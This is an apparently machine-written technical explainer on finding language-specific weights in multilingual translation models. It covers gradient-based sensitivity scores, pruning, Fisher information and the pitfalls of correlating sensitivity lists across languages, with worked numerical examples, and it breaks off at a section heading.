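# Locating language-specific parameters in multilingual translation models by sensitivity and pruning

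## Shared weights in multilingual translation models, and what pruning can test

A multilingual translation model is a neural network that translates between many languages with a single set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The alternative is a separate network for each translation direction, so that Zulu to English and English to Zulu each need their own. Johnson, Schuster and colleagues (2016) calculated in *Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System* that Google's translation service, which already covered more than 100 languages, would have needed about 10,000 networks to handle every direction, and over 200 even if it translated only to and from English.

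Engineers choose a shared network's size and training text, but training determines which of its millions or billions of weights handle which language. The weights are unlabelled, so finding the ones used for Zulu, for example, requires measurement. One way to do this is pruning, which means setting some weights to zero and seeing which translations get worse.

### How one network handles many languages

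The standard design is the encoder-decoder Transformer. A tokenizer splits the source sentence into tokens (words or pieces of words), and an embedding table maps each token to a list of numbers. The encoder updates these lists to reflect each token's context. The decoder then produces the translation one token at a time, using the encoder's output and the tokens already produced.

Both halves are stacks of layers with two main kinds of components. An attention head computes, for each token, how much to take from each of the other tokens, and mixes their numbers in those proportions. A feed-forward layer consists of neurons and works on each token separately. A neuron multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the products, applies a simple function to the sum and passes the result on.

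Asking which weights are language-specific is a much finer question than asking which neurons or heads are. In *More Parameters?*, Khan, Akella and colleagues (2021) trained a fairly small Transformer with six encoder layers, six decoder layers, eight heads per attention block, 512 numbers per token and 2,048 neurons in each feed-forward layer. Each of these neurons has 512 incoming and 512 outgoing weights, each head has about 131,000 weights, and the layers together have about 44 million.

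A small change to the data lets one such network write in many languages. Johnson and colleagues put an artificial token in front of each source sentence to indicate the target language, and changed nothing else. They did not mark the source language, so the network has to infer it from the sentence. Their network was an LSTM, an older design that reads a sentence step by step, but the token works unchanged in Transformers. Some later models use one token for the source language and another for the target, including the model that *Learning Language Specific Sub-network for Multilingual Machine Translation* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) starts from. The same weights process everything after the tokens, whatever the language.

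According to *North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues, 2026), the field has moved almost entirely from dedicated translation models to large language models, for which translation is one of many tasks. The exceptions are mostly in low-resource translation. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) still uses small dedicated models for bulk translation. In *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026), specialised models of 1 to 8 billion weights, all built from a general model and one of them encoder-decoder, matched or beat a general model of 70 billion.

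Training a translation model means lowering a number, the loss, that measures how badly the network predicts known translations. Lin and colleagues write it as a sum over all directions and over all sentence pairs in each:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{i} \sum_{(x,y) \in D_i} -\log P_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here θ stands for all the weights, D_i for the sentence pairs of direction i, x for a source sentence and y for its reference translation. The correct next token adds 0.69 to the loss if the network gives it a probability of 0.5, and 2.30 if the probability is 0.1.

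The gradient contains a slope for each weight, which is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly and the others stayed fixed. Training moves each weight a small step downhill. Because the loss is a sum over translation directions, each slope is also a sum over them. A larger value of some weight may lower the loss on Zulu sentences while a smaller value lowers it on Swahili sentences, and the weight ends up somewhere in between.

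The outcome is measured with two scores, perplexity and BLEU. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a network that gives every correct token a probability of one tenth has a perplexity of 10. Lower is better. BLEU compares finished translations with a human reference and runs from 0 to 100 according to how many short sequences of words or subwords they share. The result depends on how the software splits the text, so BLEU scores from different papers are rarely comparable, and differences within one paper are more reliable.

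### Transfer and interference

Sharing weights can improve translation. Johnson and colleagues trained networks on two source languages at a time, always with English as the target, and compared them with single-pair networks of the same size. The shared network scored higher in every case, by between 0.05 and 1.27 BLEU, even though each language had only part of the network's capacity. Researchers call this benefit transfer, and it matters most for languages with little training text.

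The clearest case of sharing is zero-shot translation, which is translation between two languages that never appeared as a pair in training. A network trained on English with Portuguese and English with Spanish, in both directions, scored 24.75 BLEU from Portuguese to Spanish, compared with 31.50 for a network trained on that pair. So at least some of what the network computes for one pair carries over to another. It carries over less well between distant languages. From Spanish to Japanese, translating directly scored 9.14 BLEU, while translating through English scored 18.00.

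Sharing weights can also reduce translation quality, which is called interference. When Johnson and colleagues reversed the arrangement, with English as the source and French and German as the targets, English to French lost 2.11 BLEU if they repeated the smaller German dataset to match the French. Without the repetition, English to German lost 2.06 instead. Training twelve pairs in one network of 255 million weights lowered BLEU by 1.72 on average, and enlarging the network to 650 million weights reduced the loss to 0.76.

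Languages with plenty of data tend to lose the most from sharing weights. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, a network for Hebrew and English alone scored 39.11 on translation into English, while the nine-language network scored 36.86. Lin and colleagues attribute this to averaging, since one set of weights has to serve every translation direction. The loss does not have to grow with the number of languages, though. Alastruey and colleagues cite NLLB, Meta's 200-language model, as proof that careful data collection and design choices can prevent it.

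An engineer who knew which weights several languages share and which serve mainly one could give separate weights to a language the model translates poorly, update the model for Wolof without affecting Swahili, or cut a smaller model for users who need only a few languages. In *Language-Aware Multilingual Machine Translation with Self-Supervised Learning*, Xu, Maillard and Goswami (2023) wrote that no clear framework existed for learning language-specific weights systematically. Their method starts with sensitivity, an estimate of how much the loss on one language's text would change if a given weight were set to zero.

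### Pruning, and two early results

Pruning a network means removing some of its weights, in practice by setting them to zero. A mask records which weights stay, with a one for each weight kept and a zero for each weight removed.

Unstructured pruning removes individual weights anywhere in the network, while structured pruning removes whole neurons, attention heads or layers. Structured pruning makes a network smaller and faster on ordinary hardware, whereas unstructured pruning sets weights to zero and leaves the matrices the same size. But unstructured pruning can locate language-specific parameters more precisely, because a neuron with a thousand weights may well serve several purposes.

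One-shot pruning removes all the selected weights in a single step, while gradual pruning removes a few at a time, usually with more training in between. Both need a rule for choosing which weights to remove. Magnitude pruning, the oldest rule and the one that takes the least computation, removes the weights closest to zero on the assumption that they contribute least.

Whether to retrain after pruning is probably the most important choice for anyone using pruning as a probe. Without retraining, a drop in quality reflects what the original network was using, but retraining lets the surviving weights take over the work of the missing ones, so the result shows how well a network of that size could perform. Of the two best-known early results on multilingual translation models, one used retraining and the other did not.

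Khan and colleagues worked with TED talks in English and eight other languages, from Arabic with 214,000 sentence pairs down to Belarusian with 4,500. They pruned 50 to 70% of the trained network by magnitude in one step, which lowered BLEU by only 0.29 to 1.98. They concluded that even a nine-language model is highly redundant.

After removing half the weights, they trained the remaining ones for ten more epochs (passes through the data) on the same text. They did not prune the embeddings, which hold at least 20 million weights with a vocabulary of 40,000 tokens, compared with about 44 million in the layers. The 0.29 is an average over only four languages with plenty of data (Arabic, German, Hebrew and Italian), in both directions, so it does not show how pruning affected Belarusian. Even among these four, the loss varied, with German to English losing 0.03 and Hebrew to English 0.57.

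They then retrained the freed weights for one language pair at a time while the rest stayed fixed. The eight high-resource directions averaged 1.36 BLEU above the original network. Arabic-to-English BLEU rose from 31.33 to 33.01 when Arabic had all the freed weights, half the prunable total, and still reached 32.68 with an eighth. This suggests that a small set of weights reserved for one language pair relieves most of the interference, though some of the gain may come from the extra training on Arabic.

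Mohammadshahi, Nikoulina and colleagues (2022), in *What Do Compressed Multilingual Machine Translation Models Forget?*, pruned without retraining. They took M2M-100, a model with about 12 billion weights and 100 languages, and removed the smallest weights of each layer, including the embeddings. They measured quality with spBLEU, which computes BLEU on subword pieces from one common tokenizer to make languages easier to compare. The average over 3,763 directions was 22.44 before pruning, 20.95 with 30% of the weights removed and 15.12 with 45% removed. Retraining may not explain the whole difference between that last drop, a third of the score, and Khan and colleagues' 0.29, because the models, the test texts and the treatment of the embeddings also differ.

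Losses also varied widely around the average. At 30% pruning, pairs with less training text lost more. The target language mattered most, and translation into a low-resource language suffered far more than translation out of one. Mohammadshahi and colleagues had kept only directions where the intact model scored above 12, so the test excluded the weakest pairs. In the sentences that pruning damaged most, the most noticeable faults were fluent text unrelated to the source and output in the wrong language. Wrong-language output rose from 6.4% to 30.3% of those sentences at the heavier setting.

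Pruning improved translation for some language pairs, mostly those with a moderate amount of training data. The pruned model correctly translated an Afrikaans sentence about railway sleepers that the intact model had rendered as a list of vegetables. Mohammadshahi and colleagues suspect that pruning removed errors the model had memorised from badly aligned sentence pairs. This is a reasonable guess, but they did not test it against the training data.

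Both results are now out of date as ways to shrink a translation system. *Findings of the WMT 2026 Shared Task on Model Compression* (Gowda, Gaido and colleagues, 2026) reports on this year's compression contest at WMT, the main machine translation conference. Quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits, cut a 12-billion-weight language model to about a quarter of its size on disk with no measurable loss of quality. Aggressive structured pruning badly damaged the model. When one team removed half of the feed-forward neurons and also quantized the rest, the estimated quality from Czech to German fell from 56 to 26. Fine-tuning brought it back to 44.

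Pruning is now less favored as a compression method, but it is still useful for locating parameters because it removes specific, known weights and leaves the others unchanged. Quantization is unsuitable for this because it changes nearly every weight slightly.

### Three questions to keep apart

Papers on language-specific weights tend to conflate three questions that can have different answers: whether a weight matters, whether it matters more for one language than for the others, and whether removing it harms only that language.

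Khan and colleagues' experiment bears only on whether large groups of weights matter. It showed that a nine-language network can perform well without half of its layer weights, but not that the original network did not use them.

Finding out whether a weight matters more for one language requires measuring its importance on text in several languages. Mohammadshahi and colleagues measured the damage from pruning separately for each language, but they chose which weights to prune without regard to language. Their experiment cannot show whether a low-resource language lost the most quality because it depended on small weights or because its translations were already so fragile that any disturbance would have damaged them.

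Even a good comparison of a weight's importance across languages is not enough to predict what deleting the weight will do. Suppose that zeroing one weight raises the loss by 0.010 on Zulu and by 0.008 on each of seven other languages. The weight matters more for Zulu, but deleting it harms translation in all eight languages. Zeroing another weight might raise the loss by 0.0001 on Zulu and by a hundredth of that on the others. That weight is a hundred times as important for Zulu, but removing it would probably not change any translations.

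The effects of deleting individual weights do not simply add up, because weights can compensate for one another. A thousand deletions that are each harmless alone can do serious damage together.

Only deleting the weights and testing the other languages as well as the intended one can show that the harm is confined to the intended language. A deletion is selective if it harms that language much more than the others. To attribute the result to the choice of weights, the experimenter also has to compare it with deleting an equal number at random, because the low-resource languages in M2M-100 were harmed most by a pruning rule that did not target them. The experimenter also has to specify the translation direction, because Zulu to English uses the weights that process Zulu input, while English to Zulu uses those that produce Zulu output, and a deletion could easily damage one direction and spare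 the other.

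## Computing a sensitivity score for each weight and language

The most direct way to find out how much translation from Zulu depends on one weight is to set that weight to zero, leave the others alone and measure the loss on Zulu text again. Xu and colleagues define sensitivity this way. For a weight θ_i and a batch b_l (a group of sentence pairs in language l that the network processes together), the exact sensitivity is

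$$S(\theta_i, b_l) = |\mathcal{L}(\Theta, b_l) - \mathcal{L}(\Theta_{-i}, b_l)|$$

Θ is the set of all weights, and Θ_{-i} is the same set with θ_i set to zero. If the average loss per token is 2.30 with the weight in place and 2.31 without it, the sensitivity is 0.01.

Because the score is an absolute value, a weight also scores high if deleting it lowers the loss. This could easily happen in a model where languages interfere with each other. A weight whose value improves Swahili translations may make Zulu translations worse, and its Zulu sensitivity is then high even though it does not help with Zulu.

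For pruning, the absolute value still seems to be the better choice. In *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016) deleted feature maps (the outputs of individual filters) from an image classifier one at a time. Pruning the maps with the smallest absolute change in loss kept accuracy higher than pruning by signed change, which starts with the maps whose removal lowers the loss. But the absolute value discards the sign, which is useful for identifying which language a weight serves.

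Applying the definition directly is impractical because Xu and colleagues' model has 242 million weights, and each would need its own run of the network on every batch. At ten runs per second, one batch would take about nine months. In *Optimal Brain Damage*, Le Cun, Denker and Solla (1990) already considered this too laborious for a network of about 2,600 weights.

### Estimating the change from the gradient

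The usual shortcut replaces the deletion with a calculation from the slope. If all other weights stay fixed and θ_i changes by a small amount d, the loss changes by about g_i × d, where g_i is the weight's entry in the gradient. This is the first term of a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point from its slope, its curvature and so on. Setting the weight to zero means changing it by −θ_i, so the estimated change in loss is −g_i θ_i, and the first-order sensitivity is

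$$S(\theta_i, b_l) \approx |\theta_i \, g_i|$$

A weight of 0.05 with a slope of 0.2 scores 0.01.

Estimating the effect of deleting each weight from its slope takes much less computation than deleting the weights one at a time, because all the slopes belong to the same intact network, whereas each deletion creates a different network that has to be run separately. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing these slopes, starts from the loss and works back through the layers, reusing at each layer the slopes computed for the layer above. One backward pass takes roughly as long as two ordinary runs and gives the slopes of all 242 million weights. Multiplying each slope by its weight adds very little time.

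*Resource-Efficient Pruning for Transformer via Low-Rank Importance Estimation* (2026) describes computing and storing gradients as the remaining obstacle for methods of this kind, and aims to reduce the resources this takes. Keeping a running total for each weight takes about 1 GB of memory per language for a model of 242 million weights at 32-bit precision, and 52 GB for a model of 13 billion.

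### The estimate for a single weight

A network with one weight w and the loss L = 2(w − 1)² shows how far off the estimate can be. The loss is lowest at w = 1 and equals 2 at w = 0. Its slope is 4(w − 1), and its curvature h, the rate at which the slope changes, is 4 everywhere.

| w | Actual change in loss when w becomes 0 | First-order term, −gw | Curvature term, ½hw² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +0.38 | +0.36 | 0.02 |
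| 0.5 | +1.50 | +1.00 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 | +2.00 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 1.1 | +1.98 | −0.44 | 2.42 |

The first-order estimate is good at w = 0.1, where the weight is far from its optimum and close to zero. At w = 1.1, the exact sensitivity is 1.98, but the estimate is 0.44. The estimate also has the wrong sign before the absolute value is taken, because reducing w from 1.1 to 0 lowers the loss at first and then raises it. At the optimum, w = 1, the exact sensitivity is 2 and the estimate is 0.

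Because this loss is quadratic, the curvature term alone is exact at the optimum, and the two terms together are exact in every row. A real network's loss is not quadratic, so even both terms would only be an approximation.

A score based on the slope of the loss seems poorly suited to a finished model, since training moves weights towards values where that slope is zero. Researchers have dealt with this by using the curvature or by measuring the slope on many small samples of text.

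### Scores based on curvature

Le Cun and colleagues took the first route. They expanded the loss to the second term, which for a single deleted weight gives

$$\Delta \mathcal{L} \approx -g_i \theta_i + \tfrac{1}{2} h_{ii} \theta_i^2$$

Optimal Brain Damage then assumes that training has reached a minimum, so the slope is zero and only the second term remains. It also assumes that the loss is nearly quadratic and that the effects of deleting individual weights add up. The score for each weight is therefore ½h_{ii}θ_i².

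Assuming additivity saves a great deal of computation. The full table of second derivatives, called the Hessian, has an entry for every pair of weights, or about 6.5 million entries for the network Le Cun and colleagues used. A model with 242 million weights would need about 59 quadrillion. The score needs only the entries that pair each weight with itself, and calculating those took Le Cun and colleagues about as much computation as the gradient.

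*Optimal Brain Damage* tested the score on a network that recognised handwritten digits. Deleting weights in order of this score raised the error much less than deleting the smallest weights first. The sum of the deleted weights' scores also predicted the error well until about 800 weights, or 30%, were gone. After that the prediction was too low, partly because of interactions between the deleted weights. Hassibi and Stork (1992), in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, used all the second derivatives instead, and reported that Optimal Brain Damage often removes the wrong weights.

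Optimal Brain Damage drops exactly the term that the first-order score keeps. Molchanov and colleagues explained in 2016 why the dropped term can still be useful. Near a minimum, the product of slope and value averages to zero over the data, but on any one example it is usually positive or negative. If the products follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, their average absolute value is

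$$\sigma \sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80\,\sigma$$

The average absolute value measures how much the product varies from one example to the next, and it does not fall to zero when training converges.

In a classifier adapted to photographs of birds, the first-order score had an average rank correlation within a layer of 0.73 with the measured effect of deleting each feature map, compared with 0.59 for the curvature score and 0.27 for the size of the weights. In another network, trained on the general image collection ImageNet, the three correlations were nearly equal, at 0.58, 0.58 and 0.57.

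*Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues, 2019) squared the product instead of taking its absolute value, which doesn't change the ranking on a single batch. In ResNet-101, a much deeper image network, scores computed from the filters' own weights had a rank correlation of 0.87 with exact deletion across all layers, compared with 0.59 for magnitude.

These results are encouraging, but they concern whole filters in image networks and do not show that the estimate is accurate for single weights in a translation model. Anyone using the score could check this by zeroing a thousand random weights one at a time and comparing the exact sensitivities with the estimates. At ten runs per second, each batch would take under two minutes.

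### Averaging over batches

Xu and colleagues compute the first-order score on 500 random batches for each language and average the results:

$$\bar{S}_l(\theta_i) = \frac{1}{500} \sum_{k=1}^{500} |\theta_i \, g_{k,i}|$$

where g_{k,i} is the slope of weight i on the k-th batch in language l. In practice the procedure for one language is:

1. Load the trained model and draw a random batch in that language.
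2. Run the model on the batch, compute the loss and run one backward pass.
3. Multiply each weight by its slope, take the absolute value and add it to that weight's running total.
4. Clear the gradient and repeat with the next batch.
5. After 500 batches, divide every total by 500.

Eight languages require 4,000 backward passes, during which the weights do not change. The result is one list of 242 million sensitivity scores per language, with the weights in the same order in every list.

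The absolute value has to come before the average. If w = 1 and the slope is +0.1 on one batch and −0.1 on another, taking absolute values first gives an average score of 0.1. Averaging first gives zero, which makes the weight look irrelevant. This mistake is easy to make because common software adds each new gradient to a running total until the user clears it.

*An Efficient Sparse Fine-Tuning with Low Quantization Error via Neural Network Pruning* (2025) uses the other order, taking the absolute value after averaging over the data. This score measures the average slope, so papers that call it "Taylor importance" are using a different measure from Xu and colleagues.

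Even in Xu and colleagues' formula, some averaging happens before the absolute value, because the slope on a batch is already an average over the sentences in it (or a sum, depending on the software). Opposite slopes within a batch therefore cancel. If the average slope is zero and sentences vary independently, a batch of B sentences has a score of about

$$0.80 \, |\theta_i| \, \frac{s_i}{\sqrt{B}}$$

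where s_i is the standard deviation of the slope from sentence to sentence. Batches four times as large halve the score. With one enormous batch containing the whole dataset, the score would be the absolute value of the average slope, as in the version with the other order.

Near convergence, the score largely tracks gradient fluctuation. In a multilingual model, it can also reflect a nonzero average slope for an individual language, because training brings only the slope of the combined loss close to zero. A weight whose value is a compromise between Zulu and Swahili may still have an average slope of +0.1 on one and −0.1 on the other.

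A language's sensitivity list therefore combines a consistent slope, which may reflect conflict with other languages, with fluctuation around that slope. Larger batches reduce the fluctuation but not the slope, so I expect batch size to affect how similar two languages appear.

Recording the signed average alongside the score would separate the two. With 500 batches, the standard error of that average is about 4.5% of the batch-to-batch standard deviation, so even a fairly weak consistent slope would show up. If the slopes are normally distributed around zero, the score's random error for each weight is about 3% with 500 batches, compared with 14% with 30.

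### The link to Fisher information

Fisher information measures how strongly a model's predicted probabilities respond to a small change in a weight. For weight i it is the average squared slope of the log-probability of an output:

$$F_{ii} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(y \mid x)}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p_\theta(y \mid x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2\right]$$

The inputs x come from the data, and the outputs y come from the model's predictions. Many researchers instead use the reference outputs from the dataset, which gives the "empirical Fisher". Since the loss is the negative log-probability of the reference, the empirical Fisher for a weight is the squared slope of the loss with respect to that weight, computed separately for each example and then averaged.

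If the model's predictions match the real distribution of outputs, Fisher information equals the curvature of the loss. Theis, Korshunova and colleagues (2018), in *Faster Gaze Prediction With Dense Networks and Fisher Pruning*, used this to replace the curvature in the Optimal Brain Damage score:

$$\Delta_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\theta_i^2 \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} g_{n,i}^2$$

where g_{n,i} is the slope of weight i on example n. This score rises with the size of the weight and the typical size of its slope, just as Xu and colleagues' score does. When the slopes are normally distributed around zero, the two rank weights in nearly the same order. This explains how a score built from slopes can work at a minimum: the fluctuation of the slope stands in for the curvature. Theis and colleagues found that their score and Molchanov and colleagues' earlier one performed similarly when they pruned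 a network that predicts where people look in an image.

However, the empirical Fisher can be a very poor substitute for the curvature. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019) showed in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* that it equals the variance of the slope plus the square of the average slope. They also showed that it matches the curvature only under strong conditions, namely that the model can represent the true distribution and that there is enough data for the model's size.

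Extending the one-weight example shows the problem. Let the loss on sentence n be 2(w − x_n)², where x_n is the best value of w for that sentence, and let the x_n be normally distributed around 1. The average loss has the same shape as before, so deleting w = 1 still raises it by 2, no matter how much x_n varies between sentences.

| | Sentences vary widely (standard deviation 0.5) | Sentences vary little (standard deviation 0.1) |
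|---|---|---|
| Exact sensitivity on the average loss | 2 | 2 |
| Curvature score | 2 | 2 |
| Score from the empirical Fisher | 2 | 0.08 |
| First-order score, one sentence per batch | 1.60 | 0.32 |
| First-order score, 100 sentences per batch | 0.16 | 0.032 |

The Fisher score is correct in the first column because this loss corresponds to a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the sentences in that column vary by that amount. In the second column, the Fisher score is 25 times too small. The first-order score differs by a factor of five between the columns at either batch size. Two languages could therefore depend equally on a weight but have very different sensitivity scores because the sentences of one vary more.

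Memorisation is a related risk. Kunstner and colleagues point out that a large network can fit its training examples almost perfectly, which drives the slope for each example towards zero while the curvature generally stays above zero. Xu and colleagues had 2.1 million sentence pairs for Swahili and 9,000 for Wolof. If the model has memorised much of the Wolof text, scoring on that text will make Wolof's sensitivities too small.

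*On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) compared several ways of computing Fisher information for a method that protects important weights while a network learns new tasks. On a simple digit task, squaring the gradient of each batch of 128 images, rather than of each image, required a protection strength orders of magnitude larger. On a harder image task, with the best strength for each, accuracy was almost the same, at 83.4% for batches and 83.3% for single images. Exact computation reached 84.9%. This suggests that batching changes the scale of the scores more than their usefulness, at least for small image classifiers.

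### Choosing the text

A language's sensitivity list also depends on the text used to compute it. If the Wolof sentences are mostly religious and the Swahili ones mostly news, the difference between the two lists reflects subject matter as well as language. The cleanest remedy is to score every language on translations of the same sentences. FLORES-200, which Xu and colleagues used for evaluation, provides such translations. Its development set has only about a thousand sentences, so the batches would have to be small, but the model has not trained on them.

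Xu and colleagues do not say which text they used for scoring or how large the scoring batches were. Their training batches had 30,000 tokens. At that size, and with about 30 tokens per sentence, the entire Wolof dataset would fill nine batches. Scoring on 500 batches would therefore go through the Wolof data more than fifty times, but would cover only about a quarter of the Swahili data.

Averaging over the same number of batches for each language stops languages with more text from automatically scoring higher. The batches should also have similar numbers of tokens and sentences, because batch size affects the scores. Even then, one language's scores may be higher overall than another's, because bad predictions produce larger gradients. When the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.9, the gradient at that token's logit has a magnitude of 0.1, compared with 0.9 when the probability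 is 0.1. A poorly translated language can therefore have higher sensitivities for nearly every weight. Dividing each language's scores by their average removes a uniform difference, but not differences that vary from weight to weight.

### Choosing the weights

Xu and colleagues score all the parameters, including the embeddings. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 1,024 numbers per token, one embedding table holds about 33 million weights. The model's total size is consistent with two such tables, which together would hold about 27% of all weights. In a table that serves only the input, the row for a token that never occurs in the Swahili text has a slope of exactly zero on Swahili. If the token is common in Zulu, its weights look perfectly Zulu-specific, and they are, but only because the two languages use different words. Reporting the embeddings separately would keep readers from mistaking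 this difference in vocabulary for specialisation in the layers.

Normalisation weights need separate treatment for a different reason. A normalisation layer rescales the numbers passing through the network and multiplies each by a trained weight. These weights are few, but each affects every token. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Linguistic Regions in Large Language Models*, reset a single normalisation weight in the 13-billion-weight version of LLaMA-2, a general language model, to its value before training. Perplexity rose from 5.865 to 83,224, while changing other randomly chosen weights in the same way had no noticeable effect. A slope measured at the trained value is unlikely to predict such a large increase, so the highest-scoring normalisation weights are worth testing by exact deletion.

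Scores from different parts of a network may also be on different scales, which matters when picking the most sensitive weights in the whole model but not when comparing one weight's scores across languages. Molchanov and colleagues' 2016 score, computed from the outputs of feature maps, had a rank correlation with exact deletion of only 0.14 across all layers of the bird classifier. Rescaling each layer raised it to 0.73. Their 2019 version, computed from weights, did not need rescaling. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues avoided the issue by selecting the same percentage of weights from each matrix.

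### Scoring a finished model or a model in training

Xu and colleagues score a finished model, whereas Zhang, Zhao and colleagues add up the scores while training LLaMA-2 further on 100,000 samples in each of six languages. Scores from a finished model describe its weights as they are, but the summed scores also depend on how the weights changed during the further training. That training may itself have made some weights more important for the new text.

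Scores can change a lot during training. In *The Importance of Being Parameters*, Xu, Koehn and Murray (2022) found that the average score of the most sensitive 20% of weights in a small German-to-English model varied widely between stages of training, while the average for the rest stayed close to zero. At the best checkpoint, the first average was about ten times the second. In *PLATON*, Zhang, Zuo and colleagues (2022) found that the scores of individual weights varied by orders of magnitude while they fine-tuned and pruned the language model BERT. They attributed this to the random choice of batches, the changing weights and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. To compensate, they used a moving average of the scores and favored keeping weights whose scores were uncertain.

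To locate the language-specific weights of an existing model, it is better to score the finished model with dropout turned off. The scores then don't vary with weight updates or dropout, and averaging over many batches reduces the variation from batch to batch.

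## Correlating sensitivity lists between languages

Xu and colleagues correlate the sensitivity lists of two languages to measure how similarly a model uses its weights for them. They interpret a lower correlation as a sign that more weights are language-specific, but several factors largely unrelated to language can also raise or lower the correlation.

### The procedure

1. For each language, write the sensitivities of all the weight matrices one after another in a single long list.
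2. Compute the Pearson correlation between the lists of every two languages.
3. Arrange the results in a square table with one row and one column per language.

For languages a and b, the Pearson correlation is

$$r_{ab} = \frac{\sum_i (S_{a,i}-\bar S_a)(S_{b,i}-\bar S_b)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (S_{a,i}-\bar S_a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (S_{b,i}-\bar S_b)^2}}$$

where S_{a,i} is the sensitivity of weight i for language a and the bar marks the average over all weights. A weight adds to the top line if it is above average in both lists or below average in both, and subtracts from it otherwise. The result lies between −1 and 1. Eight languages form 28 pairs, and every language correlates with itself at exactly 1.

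Multiplying a whole list by a constant does not change the correlation, so a badly translated language does not look different from the others just because its sensitivities are generally higher.

Here is an illustration with six weights and invented sensitivities, in thousandths:

| Weight | Zulu | Swahili | Wolof |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 2 |
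| E | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| F | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each list averages 3. The deviations from the average are −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, 0 for Zulu and −1, −2, 0, 2, 1, 0 for Swahili. The products of the paired deviations sum to 8, and the squared deviations sum to 10 in each list, so the correlation is 8 / √(10 × 10) = 0.80. The same steps give 0.10 for Zulu and Wolof and −0.10 for Swahili and Wolof. Going by these correlations, the model uses its weights similarly for Zulu and Swahili but quite differently for Wolof.

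### A few very large values

Weight F is average in all three lists, so it has no effect on the result. The next table shows how the result changes if F becomes ten times as sensitive. The last column uses rank correlation, which replaces each score with its position in the list before correlating.

| | F is 3 in every list | F is 30 in every list | F is 30 for Zulu only | F is 30 in every list, by rank |
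|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zulu and Swahili | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.89 |
| Zulu and Wolof | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| Swahili and Wolof | −0.10 | 0.98 | −0.10 | 0.37 |

One weight that is very important to every language makes all three look nearly identical, even though the other five weights differ as much as before. If that weight is important only for Zulu, the similarity between Zulu and Swahili almost disappears.

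Real sensitivity lists have many such values. Zhang, Zuo and colleagues found that the scores in BERT cluster near zero, and Xu and colleagues left the most sensitive 1% of weights out of their distribution plot to make it readable. *Information Guided Regularization for Fine-tuning Language Models* (2024) reports that only 0.001% of the weights in BERT, 0.02% in GPT-2 and 0.0009% in T5, an encoder-decoder model, have a Fisher score of 0.01 or more. Fisher scores use squared slopes, so they are more uneven than sensitivities, but the pattern is probably similar.

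A rough formula shows how much a small group can matter. Suppose a fraction p of the weights score D standard deviations above the rest in both languages, and the rest correlate at r₀. The overall correlation is then about

$$r \approx \frac{r_0 + pD^2}{1 + pD^2}$$

If the same 0.01% of the weights (24,200 out of 242 million) score 100 standard deviations above the rest in both lists, pD² is 1 and the lists correlate at 0.5, even if they are otherwise unrelated.

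Xu and colleagues compute separate correlations for the most sensitive 10% of weights and for the remaining 90%. The largest values are all in the 10% group, where they may account for much of the correlation. Restricting a list to a narrower range of values also tends to lower a correlation. The 90% group could therefore have the lower correlation even if the languages were equally similar in both groups.

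### Both lists contain the same weight magnitudes

A weight does not change while the model is being scored, so its average sensitivity is exactly its magnitude times its average absolute slope:

$$\bar S_l(\theta_i) = |\theta_i| \, G_{l,i}$$

G_{l,i} depends on the language, but |θ_i| is the same in every list. A weight of 0.5 therefore tends to score higher than a weight of 0.001 for both Zulu and Wolof, even if the slopes for the two languages are unrelated. Karl Pearson described a similar effect in 1896, in which dividing two unrelated measurements by the same third measurement makes the ratios correlate.

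The size of the effect depends on how much the magnitudes and the slopes vary. Let c_θ be the standard deviation of the magnitudes divided by their mean, and c_G the same ratio for the average slopes, taken to be equal for the two languages. If the magnitudes and the two sets of slopes are all independent, then the average of a product is the product of the averages, and this holds for the squares too. Dividing the covariance and the variance of the scores by the squared mean score gives

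$$\frac{\text{covariance}}{\text{mean}^2} = c_\theta^2, \qquad \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{mean}^2} = (1+c_\theta^2)(1+c_G^2) - 1$$

and the correlation is the first expression divided by the second:

$$r = \frac{c_\theta^2}{(1+c_\theta^2)(1+c_G^2) - 1}$$

Suppose that magnitudes and slopes are half-normal, or distributed like the absolute values of a normal variable centred on zero. The mean of such a variable is σ√(2/π) and its mean square is σ², so c² = π/2 − 1 ≈ 0.571 for both. The correlation is 0.571 / (1.571² − 1) = 0.571 / 1.467 ≈ 0.39, so two languages with unrelated slopes would still appear moderately similar.

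This figure is only an illustration, because the baseline differs between models. The formula gives 0.80 if the slopes vary little from weight to weight (c_G = 0.3) and 0.08 if they vary widely (c_G = 2). The spread of the magnitudes also matters, especially in a comparison of two separately trained models, such as the one Xu and colleagues make. If one training method makes the magnitudes more even, lowering c_θ² from 0.571 to 0.3, the correlation falls from 0.39 to 0.29 even though the slopes for the two languages are no less related.

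Deleting a large weight may well change the output more in every language, so the common magnitude is not a measurement error. But it raises the correlation between any two languages, however differently the model processes them. A correlation of 0.4 or 0.5 is therefore weak evidence that two languages share anything in particular.

### Layer-wide scale and a common target language

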